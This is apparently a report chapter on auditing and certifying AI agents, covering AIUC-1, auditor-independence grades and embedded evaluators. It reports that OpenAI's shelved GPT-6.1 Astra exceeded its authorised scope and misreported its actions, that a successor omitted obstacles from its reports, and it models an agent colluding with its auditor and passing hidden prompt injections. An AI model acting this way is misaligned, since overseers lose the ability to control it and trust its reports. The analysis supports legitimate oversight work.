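OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows why separate criteria matter. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the decision on 28 September, before the release planned for October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but internal tests found that it sometimes exceeded its authorised scope without asking the user. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately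 disclose what it had done.

An overall score that gave enough weight to completed tasks could have made GPT-6.1 Astra look like an improvement. The gain and the failures may also have had the same cause, since a model that persists through obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope.

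The decision is better evidence of a working release process than a written policy would be, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But OpenAI designed the tests, set the pass criteria and judged the results itself. Press reports named the two properties the model failed on without giving failure rates or thresholds. Outsiders therefore know that this model fell short in OpenAI's judgement, but cannot apply the same criteria to another model. The support company would have a similar problem if its supplier announced only that a new model had "met our safety standards".

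### Reporting failures, accepted risks and untestable requirements

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), and this time published some unfavourable results with it. According to the accompanying documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. After finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, OpenAI had also adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

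Customers can act on such disclosures. If the support company used GPT-6.2 Astra, it could check the agent's reports against its tool calls instead of trusting them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes a change log, which makes later revisions easier to follow. But accurate reporting was one of the two properties on which GPT-6.1, the shelved model, had failed. The disclosed comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 reports more accurately than GPT-6.1. It also does not show why OpenAI considered the remaining problem acceptable, which a stated threshold would have explained.

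A company should report an open failure together with its severity, the date of discovery, who could be harmed, any temporary protection and the expected repair date. It also has to decide which claims the failure contradicts. If the support agent sends two more emails after staff press the emergency stop, any claim that staff can halt the agent immediately is false, but the claim about disclosures under attack is not contradicted. The old-ticket search fault contradicted the claim that tools return only the verified customer's records, even though no data left the company.

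Accepted risks need a separate entry, because a reader may otherwise assume that the tests covered them. The support company accepted the risk that a fraudster who controls a customer's email account can obtain that customer's data. It should name the person who accepted the risk, give the reason and set a review date. The company benefits from accepting the risk, but its customers bear most of the harm. The company also can't claim to meet its requirement without exception, because the agent would disclose the customer's data to the fraudster. Accepting the risk would not exempt the company from a law that required better protection.

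The support company cannot test some requirements itself. For example, a customer contract might forbid the model's vendor to keep the text of tickets. The company cannot see what the vendor stores, so its only evidence is a contract clause and perhaps an audit report. The NCSC's grade for claims that rest on an assumption suits this case. The company could write: "We assume that the vendor deletes ticket text within 30 days, as its contract requires. We have not verified this."

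Other requirements cannot be tested as worded. No test can show that an agent "will resist all attacks", so the company should agree with the customer on a narrower claim before signing the contract. If the customer insists on the original wording, the company should record the requirement as not demonstrated and place the measured result beside it.

Missing tests need equally plain wording. For the support agent, the statement should say "not tested in other languages." "No failures found in other languages" would also be true, but a customer with French-speaking users could switch the agent on without realizing that nobody had tested it in French.

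## Independent audit and certification of agents

The support company wrote its own compliance statement and benefits if customers believe it. An outside auditor who did not build the agent can examine that statement. The value of the audit depends on what the auditor examines, who pays for the work, and whether the auditor is likely to notice a fault that the company missed.

AIUC-1 is the main certification scheme designed for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025.

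### The six domains of AIUC-1

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements. The FSB is an international body that monitors the financial system. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Active requirements | Example relevant to the support agent |
|---|---|---|
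| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent leaks of personal data through outputs and logs (A006) |
| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authorised privileges (B006) |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for additional risks that the organisation has identified (C012) |
| Reliability | 4 | Have outside experts test the agent's tool calls (D004) |
| Accountability | 15 | Log the agent's actions and outputs (E015) |
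| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse of the agent for cyberattacks (F001) |

Under each requirement, the standard lists controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" add. For example, under D003, which covers unsafe tool calls, the vendor should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap the rate and value of its transactions, and log every call. The vendor may also require a person to approve sensitive operations.

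AIUC treats five whole requirements as optional, including those on monitoring the agent across risk categories, flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users pause or stop the agent. A certificate alone therefore does not show that staff can stop the agent, a capability that security agencies recommend. Buyers should ask which optional requirements the audit included.

The requirements set no maximum failure rate. D004 requires a test of whether the agent makes unauthorised tool calls, but no limit on how many it may make. The support company would have to supply its own 1% criterion. It could add disclosure under attack to its list of risks, so that the outside tests under C012 cover it, and publish the measured rate with the certificate.

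### How the vendor and auditor set the scope

According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the vendor and its auditor complete a questionnaire about the agent's capabilities, its architecture and the organisation's ambitions. An internal agent with little access to data must meet fewer requirements than a customer-facing agent that handles sensitive records. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, adds in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest.

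A vendor could still start with an agent that is easy to certify. If the support company also ran an agent that only answered questions about opening hours, it could certify that agent and put the certificate on its home page. Customers might assume that the certificate also covered the agent with access to their records.

Following AIUC's own advice to the FSB would help prevent this. AIUC recommends defining the complete system under assessment, including the model version, prompts, memory, tools, permissions and the points where a person must approve an action. It also argues that assessing the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls. A certificate that listed all these components would let a customer compare the certified agent with the one on offer.

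### Who collects evidence, tests and audits

Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* lists four kinds of evidence: operational, governance, legal and technical. For the support agent, these could include records of how staff handled alerts, the name of the person who approves model changes, the contract with the model vendor and the code of the permission check. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited audit firm, describes a separate phase of adversarial testing for risks such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool use.

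In an AIUC certification, the vendor supplies the evidence, an accredited audit firm assesses the controls, and AIUC tests the agent. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which reviews it and issues the certificate. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, by the British certification company BSI, describes BSI's part as an audit of operational controls, including governance, policies and processes.

According to Schellman, AIUC's team first looks for gaps in the vendor's controls and helps to close them, then tests the agent, and the auditor makes its assessment last. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. This order is convenient for the vendor, but it means that AIUC tests an agent it has helped to improve. A tester who recommended a filter may be slow to conclude that the filter does not work.

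Sensiba says that each agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. A buyer can tell little about the strength of the test from that number alone. At the correlation the support company assumed earlier, 3,000 prompts covering 30 types of attack would be equivalent to only about 144 independent attempts, fewer than half of the 299 the company's criterion requires. A buyer should ask how many types of attack the test included and whether AIUC adapted the attacks to the agent's defences.

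### Twelve months, quarterly tests and failures

The certificate is valid for twelve months, but CompliancePoint says the vendor needs technical tests at least every three months to keep it. Six requirements call for outside testing, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks the organisation has identified, hallucinations and tool calls.

The standard also requires the vendor to decide which changes between these tests need formal approval. Its examples include a new model, a material change to the system prompt, the removal of a guardrail and a 10% change in performance on evaluations. The vendor must test such changes internally before release, but an outsider might not test the new version until the next quarterly test.

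If an agent fails a test before certification, the vendor repairs the fault. After certification, the vendor should record test results, assign someone to each repair and set deadlines according to severity. It also needs plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations that cause customers substantial losses. But the requirements do not specify which test results would lead to a certificate's suspension, so a customer could not tell whether a vendor whose agent fails 5% of the attacks in a quarterly test should lose its certificate.

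The standard changes every quarter, according to Sensiba, so vendors certified in January and October may have met different requirements. Buyers need to know which version of the standard a vendor was certified against, as well as the date of its latest test.

### Conflicts of interest and the insurance argument

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser examines the scheme's incentives in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He observes that the standard does not define an AI agent, so vendors can decide for themselves what counts as one and which product to submit. The vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser argues that promises of a fast and easy audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports, a common form of assurance about service providers' controls.

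Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit rating agencies, whose income came from the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Schellman responds to part of this concern by pointing out that it only assesses vendors and does not advise them. That separation protects the audit of the controls, but AIUC still advises vendors, tests their agents and decides whether to certify them.

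AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since an insurer has to pay claims, whereas a rating agency did not have to repay investors when a bond it had rated highly defaulted.

However, the incentive depends on how AIUC's fees compare with its expected losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that certifying a weak agent would earn AIUC $40,000 and raise the chance of a $2 million claim by one percentage point. The expected extra loss would be $20,000, so certifying the agent would still be profitable. If the chance rose by five points, the expected extra loss would be $100,000 and AIUC would do better to refuse. An outsider would therefore need to know AIUC's fees and its share of the losses before relying on the argument.

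Insurance also creates no incentive to prevent harms that never lead to a claim. If the support agent emailed one customer's address to a stranger, the customer might never find out, and AIUC would lose nothing. The incentive is also weaker if a certified vendor doesn't buy insurance from AIUC, or if another insurer bears most of the loss.

AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in outside assurance. It told the FSB that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". This candour is welcome, but it does not separate AIUC's testing role from its insurance role. One company could test the agents and another insure them, or AIUC could publish each agent's test results so that others could check its decisions.

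### Backing from the AICPA and the Cloud Security Alliance

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, on an AI assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA has long set rules for auditors and governs SOC 2, which covers the controls of service providers. The partners describe the certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

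That description comes from the partners themselves, and "comprehensive" is a strong claim to make about any test of agents. The partnership could still address one of Zeltser's criticisms, that AIUC-1's standing rests on AIUC's own authority. The AICPA could contribute and enforce rules on auditors' competence and conduct. But better rules for auditors would not resolve AIUC's conflict of interest if it continued to test, certify and insure the same agents.

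In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR Registry so that companies can look up providers with certified agents. A buyer would still need the audit report and the latest test results to judge a particular agent.

### Whether certified agents fail less often

No published study seems to have compared failures among certified and uncertified agents. The certification scheme is new, and serious incidents may be too rare to reveal a difference soon. If 1% of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need about 4,700 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

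Even a large difference in failure rates between certified and uncertified agents could be misleading, because vendors that seek certification may already be more careful than others. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the same agents before and after certification, or by comparing certified agents with those of vendors still waiting for an audit. AIUC's insurance claims could eventually provide useful data, although they would miss harms that nobody reported.

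Until such data exists, the case for certification rests on what the process does. An outside test can find a fault that the vendor then repairs, which benefits customers, but it does not show how many faults remain.

### Other routes to independent assessment

The table compares AIUC-1 with other ways of getting an outside or independent opinion.

| Route | Object assessed | Test required | Frequency | Assessor |
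|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its controls | Adversarial and reliability tests | Tests at least every three months; yearly audit | AIUC tests; an accredited firm audits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An organisation's AI management system | No set test of an agent's behaviour | Usually every three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Accredited certification body |
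| BSI's test of LLM applications | One application built on a language model | Test of the product | Each result covers the version tested | BSI |
| HITRUST's AI security certification | Security controls of a deployed AI system | Validation of the controls | Every one or two years, depending on the type of assessment | Approved outside firm; HITRUST reviews and certifies |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | AI applications, or a customer's AI operations | Review of independent evidence; for applications, this includes test results | At least yearly for customers; based on risk and after significant changes for application providers | Independent assessor |
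| Model validation in banking | One use of a model or AI system at one institution | Performance tests and a review of controls | Periodically and after important changes | Separate internal team or outside assessor |

ISO/IEC 42001 has an advantage over AIUC-1 in the oversight of its certifiers. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, and national accreditation bodies check those certifiers. Three accreditation bodies have accredited BSI for this work. Zeltser recommends checking whether a vendor holds both certificates, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation and AIUC-1 covers the agent.

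The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to verify independent evidence, including tests of functionality, performance and security. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, which focus on organisations that use AI, call for an independent assessment at least once a year and oversight by a board committee or similar body, so that the people who manage the AI systems cannot control the assessment. They also cover third-party services, so a company that bought the support agent could not leave it out.

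Banks have long separated the people who build a model from those who validate it. AIUC describes how banks could extend this separation to agents. The team that runs an agent explains its purpose, controls and test results. A separate team then challenges the test plan, the thresholds and the conditions for release. Finally, internal audit examines whether the controls are well designed and work in practice. AIUC recommends outside assessors when a bank lacks the necessary skill, independence or access to evidence.

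For example, a bank that bought the support agent might connect it to account records and give it a refund tool. AIUC suggests collecting the tool's permission settings, transaction limits and call log, then having an independent tester attempt unauthorised refunds. The bank would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A certificate for the original support agent could not replace this work, because nobody had tested the agent with the refund tool.

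### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: the people who control the auditor, the technical substrate and the evidence. The substrate is all the technology that an AI system's behaviour depends on, including its model, tools, guardrails and hosting.

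| Grade | People | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | Separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
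| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a dishonest company needs only one weakness. It could pay for a favourable opinion, exploit a blind spot that the auditor's model shares with the agent's, or alter the records. An auditor appointed by a regulator would receive a 3 for people, but its overall grade would be 0 if it used the audited agent's own model and relied on that agent's account of events.

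The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the agents, their tools, permissions and memory, including those of any auditing agent.
2. Map who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party.
3. Compare the models, tools, guardrails and hosting of the agent and the auditor.
4. Grade the records on which the opinion depends, and state what each one covers.
5. Test the agent's behaviour with tools that do not share its full substrate.
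6. Have a named person decide on the opinion, with authority to withhold it.
7. Publish the opinion with all three grades.

If either party refuses to disclose its substrate, the audit can receive at most a 1 for that part. AI systems may gather evidence at any stage, but they may not issue the audit opinion.

### The mathematics of shared blind spots

Ghanem and Al-Bander base the substrate grades on a method from reliability engineering, where two safety devices can fail together because they share a power supply. Suppose a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault with probability γ. If that does not happen, each reviewer misses the fault independently with probability *q*. The chance that all of *k* reviewers miss it is

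γ + (1 − γ)*q*<sup>*k*</sup>

As the number of reviewers grows, the second term approaches zero but γ remains. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and shared components cause 90% of those misses, γ is 0.09. Even a thousand such reviewers together would miss at least 9% of faults, whereas two completely independent reviewers together would miss only 1%.

The researchers applied the model to a fictional agent that checks purchase orders and invoices. They considered four faults: the agent missed a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, it missed a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator rewrote a log, and the agent secretly coordinated with an auditing agent. For each fault, they multiplied the chance that the auditor catches it by the chance that the auditor reports it. If the records could not reveal the fault, they set the result to zero.

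| Audit | Grades for people, substrate and evidence | Average detection | Detection of the hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different substrate, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different substrate, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
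| Regulator's auditor, different substrate, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |

In this model, an internal team with different technology does much better than an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. The regulator's auditor cannot detect two of the faults because the provider's logs contain no reliable trace of them. A company with a limited budget might therefore gain more from better records and different tools than from a more prestigious auditor.

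These percentages come from a model, not from real audits. The researchers assumed, for instance, that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches and an outside firm 90%. They took one value for shared failures from Kohli's panel of nine judges, which labelled text rather than auditing agents. The internal team in the first row detects 5.9% of the two faults it can see, but this figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions. The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find themselves.

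Readers need all three grades because the overall grade can also mislead. The researchers suggest a provisional minimum of 2 on each grade for high-risk systems. The internal team with different technology fails this minimum because it has only a 1 for people, yet it detects the hardest fault in 51.6% of cases, compared with 45.8% for an audit that just meets the minimum.

### Responses to the proposal

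Taiko Toeda, of the Tokyo company MOBIUS, replicated the calculations and commented on them in a draft of October 2026. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, who adopted his corrections, Toeda showed that data on pairs of reviewers cannot establish how many faults a whole panel would miss. Reviewers might share a blind spot, or some faults might be harder to find than others. Both explanations fit the same data for pairs, but with nine reviewers, the share of faults that all of them miss would be 4.64% under the first and 0.94% under the second. Researchers would need to test panels of three or more reviewers to distinguish the explanations.

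Toeda also objected to using two completely independent reviewers as the comparison, because none of the proposed substrate grades achieves complete independence. In the model, an agent and one auditor from a different model family and vendor would still both miss 4.91% of faults, not the 1% expected under complete independence. The corrections weaken the numerical case for avoiding shared models, but the basic concern remains, because a prompt injection that works on a whole model family could deceive both the agent and its auditor.

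Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a provider of verification services, applied the grades to his own company's records and gave the company a 2 for both people and evidence. He acknowledged that a company grading itself is not independent. His response led Ghanem and Al-Bander to add the rule that each important record must state what it covers. The next useful step would be to plant known faults in real agents and test whether audits with higher grades detect more of them.

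The grades also help explain what an AIUC-1 certificate leaves open. AIUC and the audit firm are separate organisations that the vendor pays, which corresponds to a grade of 2 for people, although the scale does not account for AIUC's insurance business. If AIUC did not disclose which models generate and judge its attacks, the substrate grade could not exceed 1. Ordinary logs controlled by the agent's provider would also limit the evidence grade to 1. The support company could improve both grades by asking AIUC which models it uses and having an outside witness hold the latest hash of its log.

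### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

Auditors of frontier model developers face a similar problem on a larger scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes assurance levels that range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. Higher levels require deeper access to the developer's unpublished information. The levels also describe how far the auditor has to trust the developer, unlike limited and reasonable assurance in a compliance statement.

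In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations and work within the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. There seem to be no published findings so far from evaluators working under these pledges, so the pledges are evidence of the companies' intentions but not yet of their models' behaviour.

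An embedded evaluator could examine versions of a model before release and observe incidents that the developer would otherwise have to report voluntarily. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it depended on OpenAI to share incidents. But access does not guarantee independence. Evaluators may hesitate to report a serious problem if the developer pays them, can end their contract and must approve what they publish. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that even full access to a system provides weak evidence if its records could have been altered.
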